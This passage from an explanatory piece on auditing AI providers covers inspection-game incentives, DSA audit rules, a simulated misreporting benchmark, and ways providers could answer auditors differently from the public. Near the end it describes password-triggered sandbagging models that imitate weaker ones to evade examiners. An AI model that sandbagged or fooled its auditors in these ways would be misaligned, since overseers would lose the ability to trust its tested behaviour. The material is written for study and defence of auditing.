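x = c/r

The equation for y also shows that the company has no reason to violate the rule if the probability of detection is at least b/(b + F). With a gain of $1 million and a penalty of $4 million, that threshold is 20 per cent. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations they look at, the regulator must inspect 40 per cent of the time to reach the threshold.

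The regulator can also turn the condition around to find the penalty that a given detection probability D requires:

F ≥ b(1 − D)/D

In the complaints example, a single neglected complaint has a 5 per cent chance of detection, so the penalty must be at least 19 times what the company saves by neglecting it. Neglecting ten complaints saves ten times as much, but the regulator is also much more likely to catch one. If the company loses everything it saved when it is caught, a penalty of about 15 times the saving on one complaint is enough. The smallest violation therefore needs the largest penalty. If the company knows the sample, the chance of detection, D, is zero and no penalty is large enough. For the 64-bit trigger and a billion random test queries, the penalty would have to be about 18 billion times the gain.

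### Why a larger penalty can mean fewer inspections

Raising the penalty in this game lowers the equilibrium inspection rate, b/(b + F), but leaves the violation rate, c/r, unchanged. If the penalty in the earlier example rises from $4 million to $19 million, the inspection rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent. The larger penalty at first makes the company more careful. The regulator then finds too few violations to justify the cost of inspecting, so it cuts back its inspections until violating the rule is as attractive to the company as it was at the start.

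People do not behave quite like this. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game for money. Some could steal from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. In theory, the stronger of two punishments should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and left thefts at 50 per cent. It reduced both, and affected thefts more than inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people only partly anticipate what the other side will do. A large company with a legal department may anticipate more than people in a laboratory, so the regulator should not rely on stronger punishment having the same effect.

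Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, without assuming that players calculate their best strategy. They simulate populations of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In their model, high penalties suppress crime, and so do penalties barely above the gain from crime, while those in between work worst. But when inspectors are extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stops mattering. The model describes many offenders, so it probably has limited relevance to a regulator who faces a handful of AI companies.

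The paradox also depends on what the regulator gains from an inspection. If the regulator keeps the fine, a larger fine also raises r, which lowers the violation rate c/r. In *Encouraging compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) tested an inspection game in which standard theory does predict that fines deter violations, and found that fines reduced violations. Bonuses for compliance had a much weaker effect than the theory predicted.

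A regulator who suffers when a violation goes undetected also has more reason to inspect. In Kolokoltsov and Yang's numerical example, the inspector loses 2 units from an undetected violation, and the equilibrium violation rate is one in four, compared with one in two without that loss.

The problem can arise even when both players are AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one model writes code and another decides whether to check it. Stronger penalties for bad code again weaken the checker's incentive to check. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep adjusting both models' rewards during training, and report that this reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52 per cent.

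### Committing to an audit rate

The regulator can avoid the paradox by committing in advance to inspect a fixed share of cases, even if the inspections keep finding nothing. The company then faces a fixed risk of being caught, and complying is its better choice if that risk exceeds b/(b + F). A larger penalty now lets the regulator achieve the same deterrence with fewer inspections. The regulator can publish the inspection rate but must keep secret which cases it will inspect.

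*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out how to set such rates when many people or firms report something about themselves. Its main example is a US welfare programme, Supplemental Security Income, which is open only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency cannot verify every claim, so it must decide which kinds of claim to audit and how often.

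In their model, each participant belongs to one of several categories and may claim to belong to another. A claim to category k brings a payment, pay(k). The agency audits it with probability p(k) and charges a penalty, pen(k), if the claim is false. A false claim is therefore worth

pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k)

on average. The agency announces its audit rates first. If several outcomes are then stable, Das and colleagues assume that the participants settle on the worst one for the agency.

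Suppose 1,000 companies each declare whether their AI system meets a basic or a high safety standard, and half of them meet the high one. In a numerical example from Das and colleagues, a company receives 1 for claiming the basic category and 2 for claiming the high one, and the penalty for falsely claiming the high category is 4. A company that meets only the basic standard gets 1 if it tells the truth and 2 − 4p on average if it lies, where p is the audit rate for high claims, so it gains by lying if p is below a quarter.

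At exactly a quarter, the company is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In the worst case every basic company lies, and the regulator's payoff is 0.25 per company. Just above a quarter, every company tells the truth, and the payoff jumps to almost 1.875. A regulator who can only guess at the companies' gains should therefore aim too high, since a few unnecessary audits reduce the payoff far less than falling just short of the threshold.

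The main result extends this to any number of categories. For any set of audit rates, participants in categories below a threshold all make whichever false claim pays best, and those above it tell the truth. Das and colleagues use this structure to build an algorithm that finds almost the best rates, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of categories. It can only come close because sometimes no best rate exists. In the example, the rate has to be above a quarter, but the regulator could always save a little by moving it closer to a quarter.

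They also find that the agency gains nothing by waiting to see everyone's claims before setting its audit rates, as long as each audit simply has a cost and penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments.

A fixed budget makes honesty harder to enforce. If all 1,000 companies claim the high standard and the regulator can afford no more than 250 audits, each company has at most a one-in-four chance of being audited, and no company gains by being the first to tell the truth. Das and colleagues prove that no auditing policy can rule out this outcome with so small a budget. But if everyone is honest, only 500 companies claim the high standard, and slightly more than 125 audits are enough to keep them honest. A regulator with 200 audits could therefore see honest reporting for years and then be unable to deter lying if enough companies started to lie at once.

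The model assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim and that no single participant is large enough to affect the totals. A dominant AI company would violate the second assumption. Its claims could also be much harder to audit than a bank balance.

### Audits that repeat

Most providers face the same auditor, or the same kind of audit, many times. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover. Suppose the inspector has one visit for two periods, and a company wants to commit one violation, which gains it 1 if undetected and loses it 4 if caught. If the inspector visits in the first period and the company has complied, the company can violate freely in the second. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with probability 1/6 and otherwise wait for the second, but the company still gains 1/6 on average.

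The company can violate safely once it sees that the visits have run out, even though the regulator inspects half of all periods and, with these stakes, a detection probability of 20 per cent should be enough to deter it. If the regulator instead tossed a coin before each period to decide whether to inspect, it would make the same number of visits on average, but the company would face a 50 per cent risk every time and would lose 1.5 on average by violating. The regulator would need enough money for an occasional second visit.

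The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, requires repeated reports and audits, and these requirements now extend to a chatbot. The law's strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission designates as very large, meaning that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population uses them each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply with the extra obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

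Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, requires providers of such services to publish transparency reports at least every six months. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they must also undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a service's first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the provider, and the audit report must be complete within a year of that start. The first audit report on ChatGPT should therefore be due around the end of 2027.

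Several of the rules are sensible precautions against a strategic provider. The auditor must choose its samples without interference from the provider and make them representative of the whole audited period. That period begins where the last audit's ended, so a provider that knows the audit dates still does not know which records the auditor will open. The auditor must also check the provider's public reports for material errors. However, the article on sampling does not mention secrecy, and a sample chosen without interference is of little use if the provider learns of it in time to prepare.

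The provider also has a good deal of influence over the audit. It selects and pays the auditor, and before the work begins it supplies the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. The auditor then bases the audit criteria on these benchmarks. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), which reviews most of the audits that 19 providers published at the end of 2024, criticises unjustified gaps in what the auditors examined and their reluctance to interpret the law.

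In the inspection game, an auditor has a reason to look only if r, the value of finding a violation, is greater than c, the effort of looking. If a negative opinion would lose an audit firm next year's contract, r might be less than c. If so, the stable outcome is that the auditor never looks and the company always violates. The DSA's independence requirements are a safeguard against this, and without them an audit may not deter violations.

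### Twelve rounds of reports

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports in 12 rounds, equivalent to six years of half-yearly DSA reports. In each round, the company reports a share s, between 0 and 1, and the number of cases n behind it, up to 1,000. In the running example, s could be the reported share of complaints that the company investigates within a day. The true share drifts slightly from round to round.

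In the rounds that the auditor audits, the auditor learns the true share and flags the report if it is off by more than

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

This is the usual 95 per cent margin of error. For shares near one half, it is 3.1 percentage points when the report covers 1,000 cases and 9.8 points when it covers 100. If the company reports 55 per cent when the true share is 50 per cent, the auditor flags the report if it covers 1,000 cases but accepts it if it covers 100.

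Burnat and Davidson test five ways of misreporting:

- *Delay* gives the true share from two rounds earlier.
- *Drift* adds 0.05 to the true share in every round.
- *Cherry-pick* takes five different estimates of the share and reports the highest, as a company might if several definitions were defensible.
- *Attrition* adds 0.05 and cuts the number of cases from 1,000 to 100 whenever the true share is below 0.40.
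- *OffAuditDrift* gives the true share in audited rounds and adds 0.05 in all the others.

They pair each of these with five audit policies. The one-shot policy audits a single round, and the periodic policy audits every third round, for a total of four audits. The scheduled-random policy audits four rounds drawn at random, but in the main experiment the company learns in advance which rounds were drawn. The sample-floor policy follows the periodic timetable and also flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases. The escalation policy starts with two scheduled audits, and if an audit shows a gap above 0.04, it audits every round from then on.

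The table shows the average round in which the auditor first flagged a report, over 30 simulated runs. Rounds are numbered from 0, and a run without a flag counts as 12. The attrition runs started from a true share of 0.30, the others from 0.50.

| | One-shot | Periodic | Scheduled-random | Sample floor | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
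| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | never | never | never | 2.0 | never |
| OffAuditDrift | never | never | never | never | never |

The data are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the misreports and the number of cases so that each mechanism would operate, and they make no claim about how often real companies behave this way. They also don't assign gains or penalties or solve for an equilibrium, so the results do not show which strategy a rational company would choose. In the simulation, the auditor always learns the true share, but a company could prevent this by giving auditors false answers.

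### Too few audits and too little evidence

Burnat and Davidson prove a lemma about auditors who fix their schedule in advance and judge reports only by the margin of error. It concerns misreports between 0.031 and 0.098, which the auditor can detect in a report on 1,000 cases but not in one on 100. The company can avoid detection in two ways. In a *coverage failure*, it misreports in a round that nobody audits. In a *granularity failure*, it bases its reports on so few cases that the misreport stays within the margin of error, even if the auditor checks every round.

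More frequent audits reduce the first problem but not the second. For example, against attrition the escalation policy found a suspicious gap at its first audit and went on to audit eight rounds, but it never flagged a report because each gap was within the wider margin. It was more useful against drift, where it flagged the misreport later than the periodic policy did but left only four rounds unaudited instead of eight.

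Requiring a minimum number of cases addresses granularity directly. At 500 cases the margin of error is 0.044, so the auditor would catch a misreport of 0.05. But the auditor would also flag an honest company that has fewer than 500 cases.

Another remedy would be for the regulator to credit each company only with the lower end of its margin of error. A reported 55 per cent would count as 45 per cent when based on 100 cases and 52 per cent when based on 1,000. Companies would then want to report on as many cases as possible, whereas the benchmark's rule gives more leeway to those with less evidence. Small honest companies would still be at a disadvantage, but the regulator would not have to accuse them of anything.

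Under the DSA, granularity and definitions probably matter more than the timetable, because each yearly audit must cover the whole period since the last one. Cherry-picking is a particular concern when providers supply their own benchmarks. An auditor who compares definitions over several years is more likely to notice a convenient change. Tech Policy Press has made such comparisons easier by building a searchable library of DSA reports for AI assistants. Scott and Jahangir (2026) used it to examine this year's round in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

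Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. When Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest company whose figures varied only by chance, policies with four audits flagged it at least once in 16.5 to 19.5 per cent of runs. A stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of audits, reduced this to 6.5 per cent or less. But with this threshold the periodic policy caught cherry-picking in round 4.2 on average, compared with round 2.7 before.

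### Published and private timetables

When the company knows the timetable (bottom row of the table), it reports truthfully in the audited rounds, and the auditor never detects its misreports in the other rounds under any of the five policies. Drawing the audited rounds at random makes no difference if the company sees the draw. The escalation policy also fails, because its scheduled audits find nothing suspicious that would trigger an escalation.

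Burnat and Davidson then kept the random draw private, so the company could no longer tell which rounds would be audited. They replaced OffAuditDrift with two other strategies. When the company added 0.05 in every round, the auditor detected it in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. When the company guessed which four rounds would be audited and reported truthfully only in those, the auditor again detected it in every run, after 2.1 rounds on average. The company had a one in 495 chance of guessing all four rounds correctly.

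The inspection game can add the incentives that the benchmark leaves out. With four audits in 12 rounds, a misreport in any round has a one in three chance of being audited. If the auditor recognises the misreport, a penalty of at least twice the gain should deter a company that must decide in advance when to misreport.

A company that can wait has a better option, which Burnat and Davidson did not test. If it knows that there will be exactly four audits and notices each one, it can report truthfully until the fourth is over and misreport in the remaining rounds. There would be 1.6 such rounds on average, and the auditor would detect none of the misreports. The regulator can prevent this by secretly deciding before each round whether to audit, with an independent one in three chance each time. There would still be four audits on average, but the company would never know that it had seen the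 last one.

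## Answering the auditor differently from the public

In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the auditor always learned the true share. An auditor who can only send queries sees only the answers the provider returns, which may not come from the deployed system. *Audit manipulation* means giving the auditor different answers from those ordinary users receive.

The best-known precedent is the Volkswagen case mentioned earlier. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the carmaker of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the full emissions controls on only during the test. Volkswagen admitted it. On the road, the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory results were accurate for test conditions but not for ordinary driving. Researchers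 at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads.

It is easier for an AI provider to answer an auditor differently, because every query passes through its own computers. The provider may recognize the auditor by a known account, a special audit interface, or questions that no customer would ask. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could detect unusual queries and send them to a different model from the one customers get. In some audits, the provider chooses the records the auditor sees, so it can mislead the auditor without giving false answers. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies a company that picks a subset of its data on which a biased system looks fair. A provider can also remove the problems an auditor is known to look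 for, as Meta reportedly did with scam advertisements that Japanese regulators' searches would find.

### How few answers need to change

Researchers have worked out the arithmetic mainly for fairness audits of systems that answer yes or no. Suppose an employer uses the company's chatbot to decide which job applicants to interview. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers:

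gap = share of men invited − share of women invited

The regulator tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the invitation rates for men and women. It submits 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and the chatbot invites 112 men and 100 women. The rates are 56% and 50%, a gap of 6 points, so the company should fail. If the company reports that the chatbot invited 102 women, the reported gap is 5 points and the company passes.

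Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove how many answers a provider must change in general. Let d be the true gap in the audit set, ε the tolerance and n_min the number of cases in the smaller group. To pass, the provider must change at least

⌈(|d| − ε) × n_min⌉

answers, where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof is short. Changing one answer affects the rate of one group only, and in a group of n people it moves that rate by 1/n. No single change can therefore shrink the gap by more than 1/n_min, and shrinking it by |d| − ε takes at least (|d| − ε) × n_min changes.

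In the balanced audit of 400 queries, n_min is 200, so changing two answers hides a disparity of 0.01. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, changing the answer for one woman would be enough, because it would move the women's rate by 0.025.

To hide violations of the rule against poison-gas instructions, the company has to change only the answers that break it. If two of the regulator's 10,000 queries would draw out violations, the company can produce a clean result by refusing those two. The regulator would then apply the rule of three to a set of answers that differs from what the public gets.

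### Why one source of answers is not enough

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, argue that an auditor with a single source of answers cannot detect a careful manipulation. Suppose the provider knows the questions and how the auditor will score them. If no set of answers would pass, every provider fails and the audit is pointless. If some set would pass, the provider can find it and send it. The auditor then receives exactly what an honest provider with a compliant system would have sent, so it cannot tell the two apart. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the provider can falsify those answers too.

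The argument assumes that the provider recognises the audit queries, knows the measure, can return any answer it likes and keeps its false answers consistent with one another. It also assumes that the auditor has no outside information about the true answers. Each available defence makes at least one of these assumptions false.

The researchers trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. Women received the favourable prediction at 24 per cent of the men's rate, below the 80 per cent that the simulated rule required. The simulated platform left this model in public use but, in the audit interface, changed unfavourable predictions for women to favourable ones. Once it had changed about 32 per cent of them, the auditor concluded that the platform complied.

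### Comparing the audit with what the public sees

To detect manipulation, an auditor can compare the audit answers with a source that the provider does not control, as testers did when they drove Volkswagen's cars on the road. For an online service, that source can be the public interface. If the auditor can match the two sources exactly and an honest system always gives the same answer to the same question, one mismatch proves manipulation.

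The match is usually imperfect. An audit interface might have a field for gender, while the public application form has only a name. In the census experiment, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed gender from the last letter of French first names and were right 94.2 per cent of the time, so an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor flags the platform only if there are more mismatches than such errors would normally explain.

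The method detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time when 127 of the 750 queries were used for comparisons. The reported detection rate rose to 100 per cent with around 340 comparison queries, but this left fewer queries for measuring the bias itself. The researchers simulated both interfaces, so they did not test whether a real platform would recognise an auditor on its public site.

The method requires the auditor to work out the error rate of the matching without the provider's help, because a provider could exaggerate it to pass off manipulation as noise. It also requires the public interface to treat the auditor as an ordinary user. Auditors can disguise themselves, but this may be legally risky. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) examined mainly French law and warned that auditors without a legal right to audit may face prosecution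 whatever they find.

A chatbot may give different answers to the same question even when the company is honest, so the regulator would have to compare rates of violations rather than single answers. That works if the public chatbot breaks a rule in 1 per cent of its answers and the audited one never does. If violations occur once in a million answers, a few thousand queries to each chatbot will almost certainly find none, and the comparison is no more informative than an ordinary sample.

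Audit queries also stand out less if they come from organisations with real cases. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many auditors, such as hospitals and employers, query a model with their own private records. The auditors share only the number of cases and the number of favourable decisions in each of two groups.

The provider can no longer pick out the audit, but it can recruit some of the auditors. In a test with 20 honest auditors, a model flagged comments about two religions as toxic at different rates, with a true gap of −0.23. Two false auditors who reported invented totals moved the estimate into the range that counts as fair, and a third false auditor moved it above zero.

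To prevent this, the auditors report in rounds, and each honest auditor gives less weight to anyone whose new totals do not fit their earlier ones. An honest auditor's totals stay fairly stable because they keep drawing from the same records, while a false auditor has to keep adjusting their totals to cancel out the honest reports. This method reduced the average error by up to 78 per cent. Even with 49 per cent false auditors, no moderately or very unfair model passed, though models close to the limit remained hard to judge. Biswas and colleagues assume that the false auditors do not coordinate, which seems optimistic if the same provider recruits them all.

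### Knowing what answers to expect

An auditor without a second source may still know roughly what the true answers should look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, call this knowledge the auditor's *prior*. In the version they test, the auditor privately collects cases with known correct answers, then checks whether the provider's answers are fair and about as accurate as a competent system's would be. Changing answers to close a fairness gap usually makes them less accurate, so a provider that changes many of them should fail the accuracy check.

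The auditor's prior has to stay secret. A provider that knows the prior can look for answers that pass both checks, and such answers exist unless the auditor has already concluded that no competent system could be fair. A public benchmark therefore offers no protection. The method also assumes that an honest provider always passes the accuracy check. Otherwise the auditor would accuse honest providers whose systems are just inaccurate.

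The researchers tried this on census data from Minnesota, where models predicted whether someone had a job, and on photographs of celebrities. Their simulated provider applied standard methods for making models fairer only to the answers it gave the auditor. It could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, often all of the model's bias.

When the audit was increased from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap that the provider could conceal fell to zero in only one of the four settings shown, where the model had to decide whether a person in a photograph was smiling. This task is easy, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. In the harder tasks, even honest models make many mistakes, and the provider can hide its false answers among them.

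Prior knowledge helps little with the poison-gas rule, because the regulator expects a refusal and a false refusal looks just like a real one. Similarly, in the fairness model, if the auditor's own reference answers show no gap between the groups, the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation, because closing the gap only brings the provider's answers closer to the expected ones.

### Canaries

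A *canary* is an audit query whose true answer the auditor already knows. The planted violations discussed earlier test the auditor's readers, whereas canaries test the provider's honesty. Suppose the provider changes m of the n answers in the audit set, which includes k canaries. Let q be the probability that a canary looks like any other query to the provider. Each canary then exposes the provider with probability qm/n, and the chance that at least one does so is

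1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

In the job example, m is 2 and n is 400. With 20 canaries that the provider cannot recognise (q = 1), the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5 per cent. The formula treats the canaries as independent draws, which is close enough when there are few of them. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, an exact calculation gives 311 canaries, so the auditor would need to know the true answers to most of the 400 questions before asking the provider.

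Canaries detect large manipulations much more often than small ones. If the provider had to change 40 answers instead of two, the same 20 canaries would detect the manipulation 88 per cent of the time.

The auditor needs to know the deployed system's answer, which may not be the correct one. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the answers from human labellers or from the provider's public service. A labeller can judge which applicant deserves an interview, but an honest provider's system may give a different answer, and the auditor would then raise a false alarm. Answers from the public service avoid this problem, but the conditions of the two-source comparison apply again.

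### Hiding the audit set among other questions

If the provider does not know which answers the auditor will examine, it has to falsify more of them, and canaries become more useful. Godinot and colleagues arrange this with *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique that lets someone fetch an entry from a database without revealing to its owner which entry they want. Their protocol works as follows:

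1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large *candidate set*, say 2,000 job applications.
2. The provider answers all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a code that commits it to these answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor secretly draws 400 of the applications at random. To fetch an answer, it sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a one at the position it wants and zeros everywhere else.
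4. The provider multiplies the encrypted list by its table, without being able to decrypt the list.
5. The auditor decrypts the result, uses the digest to check that the provider has not altered the table, and calculates the gap.

Multiplying (0, 0, 1, 0) by the answers (a, b, c, d) entry by entry and adding the results gives c, because the zeros remove the other answers. The encryption scheme allows the provider to compute this sum on encrypted numbers.

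The provider now has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because the random audit set may have a larger gap than the candidate set. Let d_C be the true gap in the candidate set, N_min the size of the smaller group there, and 1 − δ the chance of passing that the provider wants. The provider achieves at least this chance if it lowers the candidate set's gap to

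ε − √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)

Since one change moves the gap by at most 1/N_min, reaching this target takes at least

(|d_C| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min

changed answers, rounded up. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the candidate set, a disparity of 0.01 to hide and a desired 95 per cent chance of passing, the result is 220 changes. This is 11 per cent of the answers instead of 0.5 per cent, and 20 unrecognised canaries would expose the provider 90 per cent of the time instead of 9.5.

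However, the theorem's target is sufficient for passing, and the provider may pass without reaching it. In this example, the provider can reach the target only if the tolerance is at least 21 percentage points, since no gap can be smaller than zero. With the 5-point tolerance of the job example, the provider might instead remove the 6-point gap entirely. This takes 60 changes in 2,000, which 20 canaries would detect 46 per cent of the time. The provider would still fail about one audit in four by chance, because 400 random applications give only a rough estimate of the gap.

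A provider that is content to pass half the time needs just ten changes, again 0.5 per cent of the answers. The canaries are then no more effective than in an ordinary audit. Hiding the audit set therefore helps mainly against providers that cannot risk failing.

Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on data about credit-card customers, criminal defendants from the COMPAS dispute, and hateful posts. They assumed the provider wants to hide half of its gap and calculated how many answers it would change and how often 50 canaries would expose it. The table shows four of their seven settings.

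| Data and groups compared | Changed, ordinary audit | Changed, hidden audit set | Detected, ordinary | Detected, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Defendants, by gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Card customers, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

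In all seven settings the tolerance was too small for the provider to reach the theorem's target. The figures for the hidden audit set therefore describe a provider that removes its whole gap, while those for the ordinary audit describe one that removes half. This difference alone doubles the share of changed answers and explains most of the improvement. Neither method works well for the posts, because the gap is tiny and the smaller group is only 8 per cent of the data.

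The retrieval itself takes little time and data traffic. Fetching one entry from a 128 KiB table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took 1.1 milliseconds and 8 KiB of traffic. Fetching one from an 8 GiB table took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These figures exclude preparing the table and the digest, as well as answering the extra questions, which may well take more computation than the cryptography if the system is a large language model.

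The provider still knows the whole candidate set, so it can answer everything in it with a fairer model than the one the public uses. Private information retrieval cannot detect this, so the auditor still needs canaries or a second source. Proving which model produced an answer is a separate problem. The main possible solutions are zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a computation without revealing the model, and hardware attestation.

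### Models that can memorise the audit

A provider can also answer the auditor truthfully and replace the model afterwards. If the auditor might repeat its questions, the new model has to give the same answers on the audit set, but it can behave differently everywhere else. How much its behaviour can change depends on the *capacity* of this type of model, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary patterns of answers. A linear model separates yes from no with a single straight boundary, so many audited answers together largely determine the rest. A model with high capacity can memorise the audited answers and behave differently on all other cases.

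Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the questions beats random sampling with the right number from each group. This is because an answer to one question then reveals nothing about the answer to any other. The gap after the switch can lie anywhere in a range of width

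2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

Without an audit, the range is 2, from −1 to 1. An auditor who checks 10 per cent of each group narrows it to 1.8.

They also measured this range for 500 configurations of four types of model, auditing a tenth of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons (very simple neural networks) left the provider little room. Decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees, could leave almost the entire range open on census income data. On records of 395 students, even simple models became hard to audit because they had so little data to fit.

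A dishonest provider could choose the configuration that is hardest to audit and usually lose less than 1 per cent in accuracy. On the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best were easy to audit, so an honest provider would probably end up with one of those. All of these were small models working on tabular data. The theorem suggests that a large language model, which has far more capacity, would be at least as hard to audit.

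Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can widen the gap between two groups after an audit. Suppose each group has 500 people, and the model favours 60 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other. The company can widen the gap by changing the 200 unfavourable answers in the first group and the 250 favourable ones in the second. If the auditor checks 100 of these 450 answers, the company can still change the other 350, and the gap can rise by 350/500 = 0.7, from 0.1 to 0.8.

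This is the best the auditor can do with 100 checks. If the audit set must also represent both groups equally and estimate the gap to within 0.05, it has to include some answers that the company has no reason to change, and the possible rise grows to at least 0.785. The most informative sample for measuring a system is therefore not the best one for preventing later changes.

In experiments, Verma and colleagues chose the audited cases by how easily the company could change them, which left less room for manipulation than random selection. This result doesn't contradict the theorem about random sampling, which concerns changes in either direction by a model that can fit anything. But the method first sorts every case by the model's answer, and an auditor who had all those answers could keep them and check any of them later.

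A model's capacity constrains the provider only if the provider must train the model to give the false answers. Godinot and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider can also override selected answers without retraining. A linear model with such an override is as hard to audit as a model that can memorise everything.

### Access to weights, code and records

The 2024 paper on model capacity concludes that regulators need more than black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They describe *white-box access* as unrestricted access to a model's weights and internal calculations, including the ability to train it further. *Grey-box access* covers only part of this, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible word. *Outside-the-box access* means information about how the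 company built and uses the system, including its code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

Each kind of access removes a different opportunity for manipulation. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on separate computers, where the provider neither sees the questions nor controls the answers. But the public service may use different weights. The service's code can reveal whether it treats some accounts differently. An auditor can also compare the answers it receives with records of past answers to customers, as long as the provider has not edited those records.

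Deeper access also helps with problems that nobody has deliberately hidden. Casper and colleagues note that a black-box auditor cannot study a model separately from the filters around it, and may miss rare failures that a search using the model's internals would find faster. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) offers some evidence. Its method changes a concept inside the model instead of in the wording of the question, and it often found substantial bias where a black-box test found little.

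Companies worry that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. They also suggest secure research sites and legal agreements of the kind auditors in other industries already use.

Yet even full access to the weights does not guarantee that an auditor will find a hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models and another examined them. Two of the models were *sandbagging*, meaning that they performed below their ability in tests, unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but were trained to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the examiners.

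The examiners could read the models' answers, try different prompts and analyse internal activity. After 160 hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their answers looked like honest mistakes. Measurements of internal activity correctly identified one of them, but also flagged the harmless models' odd habits.

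The examiners then had another 80 hours, this time with the option of training the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example was enough to bring out the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor could still use this training to learn what a model can do, even without determining whether it was sandbagging.

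This result comes from one team of examiners, whose opponents had trained the models specifically to deceive them. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a more encouraging earlier exercise, in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The results may differ partly because the sandbagging exercise also penalised false accusations.

Companies are still far from routinely giving auditors this kind of access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on publicly available information and products. Companies that share more usually do so under individual contracts, and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. On their four-level scale of assurance, the best current practice reaches only the lowest level. They want the leading companies to move soon to the second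 level, where auditors would get more internal information and rely less on the company's own statements.

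## Improving only what the audit measures

A company can also pass an audit without falsifying any answers, by improving only what the auditor measures. Suppose an online platform carries 1,000 scam adverts, and a regulator can find 50 of them by typing likely words into a public search page. If the platform works out which words the regulator uses and removes those 50 adverts, the regulator's count drops from 50 to zero, while the true number drops by only 5 per cent, to 950.

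The regulator's search results are accurate, because the 50 adverts really are gone. But the regulator can no longer multiply the count by 20 to get the total, which worked before the clean-up because one scam in 20 was findable. If the platform had removed 50 scams at random, the searches would have found 47.5 on average, and multiplying by 20 would still have given the correct total of 950. The estimate failed because the platform chose what to remove by looking at what the regulator could find.

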